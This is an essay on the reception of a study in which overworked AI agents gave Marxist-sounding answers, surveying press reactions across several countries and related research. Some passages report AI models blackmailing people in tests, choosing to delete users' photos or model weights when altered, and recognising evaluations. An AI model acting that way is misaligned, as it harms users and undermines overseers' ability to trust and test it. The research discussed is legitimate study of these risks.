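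Some writers on the free-market right go further and argue that AI refutes Marx outright. Fischer's *AI Hammers in the Final Nail in Karl Marx's Coffin*, an essay for the libertarian Mises Institute, criticizes Marx's theory without discussing the study. In Fischer's summary, Marx expected machines to displace manual workers, who would grow poorer and more desperate until they revolted. Fischer responds that machines have made workers more productive for two centuries, as Adam Smith's pin factory example suggests they would, and that living standards rose as a result. He adds that AI is replacing strategists and executives before labourers, contrary to the order Marx expected. His evidence includes an experiment described in Harvard Business Review in which an AI system ran a simulated company and often outperformed the human participants.

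The point about living standards is strong, and Marxists have argued for more than a century over how to answer it. The point about order is much weaker. Marx and Engels defined the proletariat by its need to sell labour for a living, whether or not the work is manual, and the *Communist Manifesto* already counts doctors, lawyers and scientists among the people capitalism has turned into wage labourers. By that definition, a salaried strategist who loses a job to an AI system belongs to the proletariat.

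## Left-wing and labour commentary

Fischer's essay treated AI as the refutation of Marx, but several writers on the left, or sympathetic to it, drew the opposite lesson from Hall, Imas and Nguyen's experiment. The boldest, writing in the Indian business newspaper Mint in July 2026, ended an opinion piece with the words "And Marx passed." Others mostly wanted to make fun of capitalists, or saw the agents' complaints as a reminder of how employers treat people.

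### Irony and the machine strike

The technology site Futurism centred its report on the irony that owners turn to automation when squeezed workers fight back, because software doesn't join unions, only for the software to produce complaints too. The report ends by noting that models "built to weaken worker power" are absorbing the Marxist analysis that strengthens it.

Futurism likened the notes files to workers agitating among themselves, one of the first steps in forming a union. The comparison doesn't hold up, because a union begins with people who can answer each other and agree to act together. The notes in the follow-up experiment were closer to messages left on a wall for the next shift. An agent wrote a note because the researchers told it to, and a later agent read it but could not reply.

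Futurism also suggested that the agents' output might contain references to Marx's labour theory of value. According to that theory, a commodity's value depends on the labour time society needs to produce it, and neither of the tweets in the article is about this. One agent complained that management decides what counts as merit, and the other wanted collective bargaining, both of which are ordinary trade-union positions. Marx supported unions but found such demands too modest. In an 1865 address, he urged workers to replace the "conservative motto" of a fair day's wage with the abolition of the wages system.

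The framing also appeared in Serbian, in a Bizportal story that credits Futurism and is headlined *Ako se prema četbotu ponašate kao zli šef, postaće komunista* (roughly, "If you treat a chatbot like an evil boss, it will become a communist"). Rejecting good work is certainly bad management, but the boss's manner made little difference in the study.

The Indian Express, a liberal daily, took the joke furthest in a short unsigned editorial, *The AI agent is learning workers' rights*. It opens with *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov's book of stories about intelligent machines, in which a character says that people who oppose the machines would once have opposed mathematics or writing. The writer hears the same argument from today's AI billionaires and warns that the machine "may have its own ideas". The editorial then briefly describes the experiment and quotes the same two tweets that Futurism used.

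The editorial mentions the "machine strike" only in the summary under the headline and in the last sentence. The writer jokes that tech billionaires may not care much about human job losses but might switch AI off if a strike by machines threatened their profits. The editorial does not explain what such a strike would involve, though presumably agents would refuse work or stop halfway through it. The writer doesn't seem to expect one, and grants that language models cannot feel oppressed and may only be mimicking people.

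An AI agent strike would be weak as a serious prediction. Strikes give workers power because an employer cannot easily replace everyone at once, but a business whose agents stopped working could delete their notes files and start new sessions, or switch to another company's model. The researchers also did not report any agent refusing to work.

Choudhary (2026), in *The AI Agent Is Learning Workers' Rights*, summarised the editorial for candidates in India's civil service exams and dated it 20 May. According to the summary, the Indian Express wants India to amend its social security law so that companies cannot leave decisions about gig workers entirely to algorithms. The editorial contains no such proposal, and the summary mentions neither the experiment nor a strike. Some students who relied on the summary may therefore have misunderstood the editorial.

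### The agent as witness

Davi Ottenheimer made a more serious argument in *Why Stanford Says AI Agents Become Marxist*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin that was online by 16 May. Ottenheimer wrote that the people who build AI agents believe they have got rid of the witness to labour, meaning the worker who can testify to how an employer treats people, but that they have actually built "a witness of unprecedented fidelity".

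The argument is that an employer can dismiss a human worker's complaint as self-interested because the worker wants better pay; a machine has no class and nothing to gain, but it still gives "the testimony of Marx" when put in the worker's position. Ottenheimer thinks what the agents say is an average of everything people have ever said about being used.

People tend to trust a witness with no stake in the outcome, but a model's testimony about bad jobs is hearsay, since it learned from text how people talk about them. That text is also skewed, because people with a grievance about work probably write about it more than contented people do. If the agents' output accurately averaged what people say about work, Sonnet would probably not have been the only model to become more favourable to unions.

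Ottenheimer also expects this witness to describe the conditions of its use "in the most exact possible terms". The survey answers suggest otherwise, since they barely reflected whether the pay was fair or the manager polite, details a human witness would probably mention first.

Most of the post is about Leland Stanford, the railway magnate and politician who founded the university. In his inaugural speech as governor of California in January 1862, Stanford called Asian immigrants "an inferior race". Ottenheimer writes that within two years Stanford's Central Pacific Railroad depended on Chinese workers, who made up 90% of its workforce and did its most dangerous jobs. Ottenheimer connects this history to the internment of Japanese Americans in 1942, and argues that researchers at a university with such a past have no standing to cast Marx as the "rogue".

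The railway illustrates exploitation better than anything that happened to Worker C, but it has little bearing on the study. Two of the three researchers work elsewhere, and Hall's remark about agents going rogue concerned agents that drift from what their users want as their work changes, which would equally include an agent that turned libertarian on the job.

### Mint's case for Marx

Mint's two writers, one of them a data scientist, made the fullest case that the experiment had confirmed Marx. They began with historical materialism, Marx's claim that conditions shape ideas. They wrote that workers are already frustrated when they turn to the wrong books, and read them because the books make sense of their lives. Since the agents' answers changed when the researchers changed their conditions, the writers concluded that the theory held.

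The experiment supports a modest version of this, because the work probably caused the difference in answers. But the line about books fits language models poorly, because they are trained on books, including Marx's, before they do any work.

Marx's claim was also mainly about class, which depends on whether people own the means of production or work for those who do. Every agent in the experiment was "Worker C". The researchers did not make any agent the owner of the text-processing business and ask for its views on unions, so the experiment compared a bad job with a better one but did not test the effect of class.

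Mint then turned to the first volume of *Capital* (1867), where Marx described machines as congealed labour: they contain the effort and knowledge of past workers, and owners use them to discipline or replace present ones. The steam loom made weaving easier but took power away from skilled weavers. Mint argued that AI companies built their models from the work of writers, coders and analysts, paid them little or nothing for it, and now mean to replace them. It concluded that nobody should build a machine out of congealed labour "and be surprised when it speaks".

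Language models can fairly be described as congealed labour, given how companies make them, but that doesn't explain the experiment. Steam looms are congealed labour too, and they don't produce demands for a union. Models talk like workers because companies trained them on language. The same models also gave different answers after different work, although the labour congealed in them hadn't changed.

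The writers connect this idea with Indian textile workers and homemakers who wear cameras on headbands so that AI systems can learn from their movements. They suggest that a housewife who earns ₹250 an hour for recording her chores may feel that the company is doing her a favour, even though it gains far more than she does.

The India Forum's *AI Needs Human Hands. Indian Workers Resist* (2026) describes a less trusting group, at a garment factory on the outskirts of Delhi. The factory's staff told tailors that tiny head cameras would show clients the quality of their work, bring in orders and lead to pay rises. The tailors suspected the real purpose was AI. One of them, Ankush Yadav, and some friends pried the cameras open, put the memory cards into their phones and found recordings of their hands and everything they had said. Their case is a better place to start looking for evidence that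 conditions shape ideas, because they worked out their own interests from what was happening to them.

The last idea Mint discussed was alienation, which Marx described in manuscripts of 1844. He argued that under capitalism workers lose ownership of what they make, the meaning of the work, their ties to one another and a part of themselves. Mint's writers saw the same losses in the grind condition, where agents did dull work with no ownership of the result, no recognition and no recourse. They concluded that the agents had "responded the way Marx predicted humans would". This is the best part of their case, though they never mention the result that most supports it, which is that pay made so little difference.

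### Exploitation or alienation

Marx used the word "exploitation" in a technical sense. Suppose a worker adds £200 of value in a day and receives £100 in wages. The owner keeps the other £100, which Marx called surplus value:

rate of exploitation = surplus value ÷ wages = 100 ÷ 100 = 100%

Unequal pay had a weak effect, which counts against a simple exploitation reading, in which the agents turned against the system because they did the work and somebody else took the reward. That reading is close to the hypothesis Nguyen described to Lichtenberg. Something about the work itself seems to have mattered more than who profited from it.

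A Marxist could object that the experiment was a poor test of exploitation. The post on Free Systems describes different ways of dividing credits among four workers, but no version in which an owner kept a larger or smaller share of what the team produced. Even the human-operated system that sometimes received more seems to have been a member of the team. Favouring one worker over another by coin flip is unfair, but it isn't exploitation in Marx's sense. An agent also can't buy anything with credits. The agents learned how the manager had divided the credits only after the task, whereas the rejections went on throughout it.

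These are good objections, but they also limit what Mint's writers can claim. If the experiment did not vary exploitation, it did not confirm Marx's theory of exploitation either.

Marx's theory of alienation offers a Marxist a better answer. In the 1844 manuscripts, Marx wrote that a forced rise in wages would be nothing but "better payment for the slave", since it would not restore the worker's dignity. Someone who believes this should expect pay to matter less than the nature of the work, and in the experiment it did. The two halves of the experiment also differed in one of the four kinds of alienation that Marx described.

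| Alienation from | What it means for a worker | Difference between the grind and light conditions |
|---|---|---|
| The product | The employer owns what the worker makes | None. Every agent handed over its summary. |
| The activity | The work is outside the worker's control and has no meaning for the worker | Large. In the grind condition, the manager rejected adequate work however well the agent had done it. |
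| Other people | Workers meet each other as rivals and the employer as a master | None by design. Unequal pay and curt managers appeared in both halves. |
| Human nature | Free, creative work becomes a mere means of staying alive | None, and the idea may not apply to a language model at all. |

*Mint* was wrong to treat the whole list as a description of the grind condition, because agents in the light condition didn't own their summaries either. But taking away an agent's influence over its own work did change its answers, while changing its pay hardly affected them.

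The problem with this explanation is that it came after the result. If unequal pay had affected the agents, a Marxist could have cited exploitation instead, and Mint could have printed the same last line. Popper's complaint about prophecies that fit any outcome did little to undermine the experiment, but it is a fair criticism of this explanation.

The result can also be explained without Marx. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), the psychologist Tom Tyler argued that people judge an authority's legitimacy largely by whether its procedures seem fair, and less by what they personally gain. A manager who keeps rejecting good work without giving a reason is clearly using an unfair procedure, and legitimacy is what the agents came to doubt. Tyler's explanation would apply just as well to a state-owned factory or a tax office. But it also doesn't fully fit the result, since Tyler counts respectful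 treatment as part of a fair procedure and the manager's tone made no big difference.

An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers might tell some agents that an owner keeps a tenth of the team's earnings and tell others that the owner keeps nine tenths. They might also let some agents help write the rubric the manager uses to judge them. If the owner's share changed the agents' answers, exploitation would be a more plausible explanation. Alienation would gain support if helping to write the rubric changed the answers, though that result could also support Tyler's explanation.

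Marxists also disagree about whether an agent can be a worker. *Reflections on Rezgar Akrawi's Article on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the libertarian communist site libcom, restates the traditional position that living labour produces value. In Marx's theory, machines only pass on the value that past labour put into them. On this view, nobody can exploit an agent, even by repeatedly rejecting its summaries.

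Jamie Terence Kelly, a philosopher at Vassar College, disagrees in *Free Robot Labour*, the book that Hughes discussed on the November podcast. Kelly argues that more advanced agents could become genuine artificial labourers who produce surplus value. Capitalists would then have the same incentive to make them "free" labour as they have with people, giving them the right to sell their work but no security. In Kelly's view, the agents would become comrades in the struggle against capitalism. Mint's piece relies on both positions, treating agents as machines made of past labour when it discusses training data and as workers with a grievance when it discusses grinding work.

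### Unions and parties

No trade union or left-wing party seems to have commented publicly on the study, although a remark by a small party, or in a language other than English, could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest thing to a party reaction is the article on Beppe Grillo's blog, whose title means "When artificial intelligence discovers the class struggle". Grillo co-founded Italy's Five Star Movement, a populist party that has drawn on ideas from both left and right. The article's link to the party is loose, because it has no byline and the party's members voted in 2024 to abolish Grillo's post as guarantor.

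The article is more accurate than Mint's or Futurism's in one important respect, because it reports that unequal pay and rude managers had a weak effect. Its last line draws the political conclusion that agents develop "digital class consciousness" under simulated exploitation. Hall, Imas and Nguyen had written only of outputs that look like class consciousness. One paragraph earlier, the article's writer had explained that the agents are not conscious and have no real ideology.

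Unions also commented on AI in the same months. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) reported in June from a convention of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions. The federation's president, Liz Shuler, complained of a "dearth of leadership" on AI among politicians. Chrissy Lynch, who leads the federation in Massachusetts, criticised an executive order on AI by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for offering more research when workers needed action. Lynch and others also declined to support the moratorium on new data centres that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want.

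In July, Jon Schleuss, president of the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, argued in Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) that only collective bargaining places meaningful limits on AI at work. Nearly 90% of American workers have no union to bargain for them. In Britain, Paul Nowak, general secretary of the Trades Union Congress, called for AI to be "designed, governed and negotiated by and for workers". His comment appeared on 29 May, about two weeks after Wired's article, in a press release from the centre-left think tank IPPR (2026). One in five workers in IPPR's survey said AI was making their job worse.

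In all these disputes the workers are people, and AI is something their employers use on them. That probably explains the silence about the study. A union that took up the agents' cause would be siding with software that many of its members fear will replace them. It would also gain little by quoting the agents as evidence about bad jobs, because it can ask its own members.

Scepticism about AI gave the socialist press a further reason for indifference. In *Marxism in the Age of AI*, an essay for the socialist magazine Cosmonaut, Villarreal (2026) complains that left-wing publications have mostly dismissed talk of artificial general intelligence (machines as capable as people at every kind of task) as nonsense and marketing. Villarreal, who expects such machines by 2040, cites an editorial in the magazine *n+1* that describes a chatbot's text as a recombination of whatever its makers fed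 it. Readers who accept that description have little reason to celebrate when a chatbot produces text that sounds like Marx.

Other Marxists who wrote about AI later in the year focused on its effects on people. In *Marx on AI*, Dillow (2026) objects to writers who ask what "we" should do with technology, because capitalists make most of those decisions and often use new machines to take power away from workers. In International Viewpoint's *Technology creates monsters. The impact of artificial intelligence on work*, Eliana Como calls AI a system of exploitation, referring to the millions of "data workers" whose labour it depends on.

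## The view that the agents only imitate, and the reply

Subhamoy Maitra, a professor of computer science at the Indian Statistical Institute in Kolkata, also thought the story was really about people. Maitra's essay in The Wire makes the fullest case that the agents were only imitating human writers.

### The machine as a mirror

Maitra argues that a model in a simulated bad job repeats arguments about exploitation from its training text. He compares the study to a "carefully staged mirror experiment". He thinks the model feels no fatigue, has no political agency, and believes in Marxism no more than a calculator believes in arithmetic.

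Maitra adds that a model trained heavily on management manuals and free-market economics might just as easily have praised hard work and deregulation. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it with the overwork experiment. If true, it would weaken Mint's claim that the agents confirmed Marx more than it would weaken the researchers' claim that working conditions affect what agents write.

Montoya-Johnson made a similar argument on the American Minvra blog to attack socialism, whereas Maitra admires Marx as an analyst. Maitra thinks the joke about Marxist chatbots distracts from a real concentration of power, as a few companies come to own the "means of computation" (the chips, data and cloud services that advanced AI needs).

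Maitra thinks so many people found the story exciting because they were worried about burnout, insecure gig work and surveillance by software. In this account, they saw their worries reflected in the agents' output and mistook this for a revelation. The jokes about bosses and strikes fit this explanation, but Maitra offers no other evidence for it.

The idea that the agents mirror their training text explains their vocabulary well, but like the other explanations based on training text, it does not account for the weak effect of pay. The calculator comparison also does not address what worried the researchers. If a shopkeeper's calculator started adding 3% to every bill after a busy morning, the shopkeeper would want it fixed even though calculators have no beliefs.

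### What the researchers accept

Hall, Imas and Nguyen had already accepted much of this in February. Their post on Free Systems quotes an X user who called Claude a fictional character in a story that the language model writes, and cites Anthropic's research on the personas Claude takes on in different contexts. Hall's persona explanation in Wired is similar. Imas told the magazine that the experience had not changed the models' weights, so whatever was happening was more like role-play.

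Weights are the billions of numbers inside a model that determine how it responds to text. A company sets them during training, and they normally stay fixed while customers use the model. What changes during a session is the text in front of the model, including its instructions, the manager's messages and its own earlier replies. Leaving aside some randomness in the choice of words:

answer = f(weights, text so far)

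Each model's weights were the same in the grind and light conditions but the text differed, so the difference in answers must have come from the text. The experiment did not make Claude Sonnet 4.5 more left-wing for its other users.

Fixed weights limit how long the effect lasts, but it can still do harm in that time, because an agent can book a flight or delete a company's database without a change to its weights. That is why Imas added that role-play could still have consequences if it affected what the agent did later.

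Hall's stronger claim to Lichtenberg was that there is "no gap" between agents' words and deeds, because "it's all the same to them". That is true of the mechanism, since an agent deletes a file by writing a command, which it produces in the same way as an opinion about unions. But the agent writes the opinion and the command in response to different requests, and nothing guarantees that they will be consistent.

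### Belief, repetition and action

Much of the coverage did not distinguish between three questions: whether an agent believes what it writes, whether it will write the same thing again, and whether it will act on it. Lichtenberg, for instance, wrote that the researchers leaned towards the view that parrots start to believe what they repeat. In the remark that follows, Hall said only that it was "totally plausible" that parroting such views would influence the agents' decisions, which could happen without belief.

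The experiment did not test belief. A questionnaire records the same answer from a convinced socialist and from an actor playing one.

Researchers have started to look inside the models for firmer evidence. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) searched 25 openly available models and found that each had a pattern of internal activity that goes with descriptions of pain but not with fear or general unpleasantness. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) reports that this pattern also responds when someone repeatedly rejects a model's work, which is very close to the grind condition.

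Tagliabue and colleagues then artificially strengthened the pattern in models from the Qwen 2.5 family and offered them buttons that would delete a user's photos, another model's weights or their own. The altered models chose these deletions in 51% to 94% of trials, compared with 0% to 5% for the unaltered models. The authors think the change disrupted the models' usual avoidance of harm more than it made them seek relief.

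This is good evidence that an internal state can drive what a model does, but it doesn't show that six rejected summaries would produce a state that strong. A pain-like signal is also not the same as a belief about redistribution. Whether anything in a model amounts to feeling is still an open question. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study of 42 models in which the models' reports of wellbeing matched their later choices between experiences moderately well. The study's researchers remained agnostic about conscious experience.

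Hall, Imas and Nguyen partly tested repetition through the repeated runs on Sonnet and the follow-up with notes files. But each agent filled in the survey only once, right after the task, so nobody knows whether its answers would have returned to normal after an hour of pleasant work.

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) had one copy of a small Llama model play a human character while another copy tried to make the character's opinions more extreme. They gave the character a questionnaire every five turns of a 30-turn conversation. Most measures rose sharply early on, then levelled off or slipped back. Because the persuasion never stopped, the results don't show how long the effect would last without it. The study's measures of behaviour were also statements, such as how much money the character said it would give to a cause.

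On action, the overwork study has no data at all.

### Whether stated views predict actions

Other researchers have tested how well models' words predict their actions. Many report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and at 0, knowing one doesn't help predict the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If the correlation is 0.4, that share is 0.4² = 0.16, or 16%.

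The study closest to politics is *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026). Barmettler gave 66 models the questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, and they generally agreed most with the left-wing parties. Barmettler then showed leading models the official summaries of 48 Swiss referendums and asked them to vote. This time, most of the eight that answered sided most often with parties of the centre and centre-right. Claude Opus 4.6 was an exception, agreeing most with the Green Liberals both times.

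A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. But eight models are too few to rule out a link, and some may have remembered the results, since GPT-5.4 matched the Swiss electorate on 97.9% of the referendums. Voting in a referendum also still means answering a question, although a more concrete one than surveys usually ask.

Hall's view gets more support from research at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients. In separate sessions, they asked the same models which recipient a user should give to. The models' preferences and advice had correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the choice involved recipients they had ranked low.

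The link mostly disappeared when Slama and colleagues measured the quality of the models' work. They told the models that each correct answer on a reading test would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did slightly worse, and two showed no clear difference. Even in the model with the strongest link, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point. The researchers found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, though they ran too few trials to detect a small one.

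These results are less contradictory than they look. "Which charity do you prefer?" and "Which charity should I give to?" are nearly the same question, so the advice mostly repeats the stated preference, whereas answering a reading question correctly has nothing to do with charity.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested effort more thoroughly. Seven models were asked to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. If the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the promised outcome preferred the work done for the higher-ranked one 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Some of these outcomes were political policies, so even a model with clear political preferences did not work harder for them.

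The same experiment also supports Imas. Telling a model that it was a "world-class" writer or translator, instead of a "skilled" one, produced the better piece in 61.2% of comparisons. Work produced under a promise to fund a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. A role can therefore affect how well a model works, even when a preference does not. But Zhou and Ackerman stated the role outright, whereas an overworked agent would have to infer its role from how the manager treats it.

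*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* offers a possible reason why roles matter. The study found an internal signal in two models that tracks which tasks they prefer. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, a signal identified in the ordinary helpful assistant also predicts and steers the choices of very different personas, including an evil one. If that holds more widely, a persona can change what a model chooses to do as well as its vocabulary.

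#### When the link holds

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined when what a model says about itself predicts how it behaves. They asked 11 models about their intentions, then tested them for risk-taking, honesty, implicit bias and willingness to give in to social pressure. When the questions and tests came in the same conversation, the average correlation between stated intentions and behavior was about 0.40, excluding implicit bias, which is similar to the figure for people. Answers to broad personality questions predicted almost none of the models' behavior.

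In separate conversations, the link between the models' stated intentions and their behaviour held for some behaviours but broke down for giving in to pressure. Detailed personas made the stated intentions more consistent across conversations but did not make the models' behaviour match them.

These findings matter for any follow-up to the overwork study. An agent that has just said in a survey that the system is unfair can still see its answers when it starts the next job, and it may act on them partly because the researchers asked for them. A better test would have some agents skip the survey and go straight from the grinding work to a decision, such as which insurance claims to approve.

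The link is weaker still when researchers ask models to predict their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) described situations from nine behavioural tests, including lying under pressure and breaking company policy, and asked each model how often it would misbehave. The predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but their answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their own behaviour just as well. The models also predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

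An agent's promise to do its work faithfully is therefore weak evidence that it will, and its talk of resistance may also be weak evidence that it will resist. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a similarly weak link between how models describe themselves and how they behave. Contreras wrote a questionnaire about habits specific to chatbots, such as refusing too often, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the models' answers and these ratings was 0.09.

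People don't always act on their values either. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.32 between the values models say they hold and the choices they make in written scenarios, compared with 0.41 for people. In *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, Andric (2025) found that models claimed to be altruistic 77.5% of the time and acted altruistically 65.6% of the time.

Hall's claim that there is no gap is wrong as a general statement about language models. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that a stated view is likely to carry over when the next task involves giving something close to an opinion. Slanted advice from a disgruntled agent is therefore a more credible risk than deliberately bad work. But most of these experiments measured preferences the models already had, and none tested whether a few rounds of pointless revision would change an agent's later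 decisions.

### Agents that recognise the test

Hall's team isolated the agents in its follow-up experiments because some had seemed to recognise the original test. Isolation can remove clues such as file names that mention a study, but a questionnaire about unions is itself a clue. Researchers would give an agent far fewer clues by watching how it handles its next ordinary job.

The problem is common in tests of advanced models. In April, Free Systems cited Anthropic's finding that its Claude Mythos Preview model suspected it was being tested in about 29% of evaluation transcripts. It also described a new experiment by Jessica Persano on whether observation changes what models do. One group of models is told nothing about observation, another works under normal research conditions, and a third is told that people will log, publish and review its reasoning. The experiment extends earlier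 work on whether models agree to manipulate statistics, and does not involve overwork.

Hall, Imas and Nguyen do not appear to have published any results from the overwork follow-up by early December 2026, nine months after Hall promised it.

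## Reports in Greece, Turkey, Hungary, Russia and other countries

Most reports on the study in other languages, even those with headlines about chatbots turning Marxist, included some form of Hall's explanation that the agents were playing a role. They differed more on other points, such as the size of the shift and whether pay made any difference.

Most of these reports appeared in the second half of May, after Wired's article. None appears to include an original interview with the researchers, so what readers learned depended on which English-language article the journalist used. Some reports don't name that article and others credit a different one, but shared jokes, quotations and odd paraphrases often reveal the source.

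### Greece

Three Greek news sites covered the study within two weeks, and their accounts had little in common. The earliest was Flash's *AI εργαλεία που εργάζονται εντατικά, αρχίζουν να μιλούν «μαρξιστικά»* ("AI tools that work intensively start to talk 'Marxist'"), which was online by 16 May. Flash credited both Wired and ThePrint, a news site based in New Delhi. Like ThePrint, Flash dated the findings to May 2026 and said the results were still awaiting publication. It also repeated ThePrint's warning that the personas the agents adopted could affect sensitive work such as hiring and insurance claims.

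Flash added a subheading about "awakening" messages that the agents sent one another, and explained Hall's "Docker prisons" as a more controlled digital environment. Another subheading referred to the system whose legitimacy the agents questioned as their "operating system", which makes their political complaint sound like a complaint about software.

LiFO, whose report was online by 23 May, ran a headline about chatbots acquiring "trade-unionist tendencies" when they work too much. It credited only Stanford University and twice cited "the article" without identifying it.

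The article was almost certainly Myle's report for Gadget Review. Myle's headline attributed "Marxist tendencies" to the agents, and the opening compared them to union organisers. LiFO follows Myle's order closely, from the vague rejections to the two tweets and the warning about businesses with thousands of agents. Both describe the notes files as a form of "institutional memory" and stress that nobody had programmed the agents' answers in advance. Myle ended with a joke that "even the algorithms are ready to seize the means of production", which LiFO translated after saying that the article ended on an ironic note.

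LiFO embedded Polymarket's post. It left out the researchers' names and some of Myle's livelier language, such as the description of "traumatized" agents passing on their views.

The most important difference between the two reports is in how they present the size of the effect. Both give the shift of 2% to 5%, but Myle added that this "might sound small" and cited the effect size of −0.6, which LiFO left out. The word "trade-unionist" suited the two tweets LiFO quoted better than "Marxist" did.

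The most reflective Greek report is in.gr's *Μήπως οι ΑΙ Αgents αποκτούν ταξική συνείδηση;* (2026) ("Are AI agents gaining class consciousness?"), published on 29 May. Its writer first looked for an official definition of an AI agent in *Artificial Intelligence for All*, a new guide from Greece's digital ministry. The guide had none, so the writer used the one Google's search engine offered.

In the Greek article, the writer then asked how anyone can exploit software, whether machines produce surplus value by themselves, and whether people are simply projecting human ideas on to them. Marxists disagree about the second question, as the dispute over Kelly's *Free Robot Labour* shows, and the writer doesn't try to answer it.

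in.gr named Wired and Fortune as sources and used both. The story of agents discussing Marxism on Moltbook came from Lichtenberg's Fortune article, as did the protest about "disposable code". Hall's remarks on role-play and on agents going rogue match Wired's. in.gr also connected the result with controlled tests in which AI models blackmailed people. It reported that Anthropic, which first disclosed this behaviour, thought that fiction about malicious AI in Claude's training data had probably influenced the model.

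The Greek site in.gr ended its report with Hall's follow-up, under the subheading "Do robots dream of Marxist sheep?", a play on the title of a Philip K. Dick novel. It asked whether agents in a windowless digital prison would still turn Marxist, or whether they were only "thinking parrots".

### Turkey

BirGün, a left-wing daily, published its report online by 17 May under a headline about AIs turning to Marxism after being made to work constantly under pressure. It did not name an English source, but it included both tweets, Hall's remark about Docker and a Gemini agent's note to its successors, a combination that suggests it drew on Wired.

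BirGün's politics may show in two places. Its report opens with the fear that AI will take people's jobs and make technology companies even richer, and its summary lists "collective struggle" among the ideas the agents voiced, though neither of the quoted agents mentioned struggle. The opening is weaker evidence than it seems, because Wired's article also began with inequality, as a joke, and BirGün may have repeated the joke as a serious point.

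HaberX, a Turkish news site whose report was online by 19 May, said the models had "rebelled". Its text is so close to BirGün's that the two are unlikely to be independent. The best evidence is their quotation of Hall's persona explanation, which Futurism had reprinted in English from Wired. BirGün shortened the quotation and added that the models were under constant pressure. HaberX has the same shortened version and the same addition, with several words replaced by synonyms.

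HaberX probably reworked BirGün's article, or both reworked another Turkish text. Two people translating separately from English might both have shortened Hall's sentence, but they were unlikely to add the same extra phrase. HaberX's article attributed Hall's words to unnamed "experts" and omitted the notes files and the Docker remark. It therefore told readers nothing about views passing from one session to another, one of the researchers' main worries.

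HaberX also replaced BirGün's opening about jobs and rich companies with a bland sentence about AI news arriving every day, but it kept the phrase "collective struggle". If the phrase began as the left-wing newspaper's choice of words, it spread to HaberX through copying, which didn't require anyone there to share BirGün's politics.

### Hungary, the Czech Republic, Estonia and Russia

In Hungary, Origo's *Ne hajszolja túl a chatbotját, mert marxista lesz!* (2026) is a short, cheerful technology item from May whose headline means "Don't overwork your chatbot, or it will turn Marxist!" It didn't reflect on the country's communist past or comment on politics in Hungary or anywhere else. Origo supported Viktor Orbán's nationalist government for years, so criticism of communism would have been in character.

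Origo credited Wired and repeated its details about the threats of shutdown, the Claude tweet, Hall's explanation about personas and the plans for more experiments. It left out Imas, Nguyen and the notes files. It mainly added a joke that the models took on the role of a mistreated worker as their "non-existent nerves" began to fray.

ČT24, Czech public television's news service, had published *Přepracované AI se v experimentu obracely k marxismu* ("Overworked AIs turned to Marxism in an experiment") by 21 May. It credited Wired with reporting the study first. Even this credit seems to come from Futurism, which introduced the study in nearly the same words.

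The rest of the Czech article supports that conclusion. Futurism and ČT24 both open with Marx's observation that workers fight back when employers push them too hard, then present automation as the employers' answer. Both compare the agents' messages to the first steps towards forming a union, and both joke that the agents were not really "turning red". Futurism likened the researchers to a robber baron, an American term for a ruthless industrialist of the late nineteenth century. ČT24 replaced this with capitalist villains from nineteenth-century literature, which Czech readers were more likely to recognise.

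ČT24 also made the article less political. It left out both tweets and Futurism's closing remark about socialism, and ended with Hall's comment about role-play. It added that anger often drives human workers to act this way, whereas machines feel no anger and probably copy what appears in articles or even textbooks on Marxism. As a public broadcaster, ČT24 may well have wanted a neutral ending, but an editor short of space could have made the same cuts. ČT24's version doesn't mention communist rule in Czechoslovakia.

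Kristjan Port, a technology commentator on Estonian public radio, was the only one of these writers to bring up the Soviet Union. In *Rõhutud TI-agentidel tekkisid marksistlikud kalduvused* ("Oppressed AI agents developed Marxist leanings"), online by 20 May, Port wrote that the agents' complaints brought back a slogan familiar to somewhat older generations, "Workers of all countries, unite!" Port listed socialism, communism and the Soviet Union among words that still frighten many citizens. Port added that the youngest generations can use the same words to protest against the mainstream, though they would presumably not want to experience the reality of that time.

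Port argued that Marxism, whatever one thinks of the solutions it offered, grew out of real working conditions: endless repetition, little control and constant fear of losing one's job. The commentary did not attack Marx, and Port did not tell listeners about Estonia's own years in the Soviet Union.

Port also worried that agents adapting to stressful work might settle conflicts in ways that people have never seen. It thought Marxism would be preferable because people at least know it. The experiment offers no evidence of new ways of settling conflicts, but its survey would probably have missed them, because counting words like "unionize" can reveal only familiar kinds of protest.

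Port does not name an English source, but the commentary includes a point Imas had made to Wired, that the models' weights stayed the same. It also criticizes journalists for writing headlines more dramatic than the researchers' caution justified.

In Russia, the technology site 3DNews also covered the study. Its wording resembles the passages that Blaze Media took from Britain's Telegraph, including the agents' call for "radical restructuring", so the Telegraph may have been its source too. This is much weaker evidence than a shared joke, because the call for restructuring comes from the survey itself and had been in Fortune's headline since March.

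### Spain, Latin America and Germany

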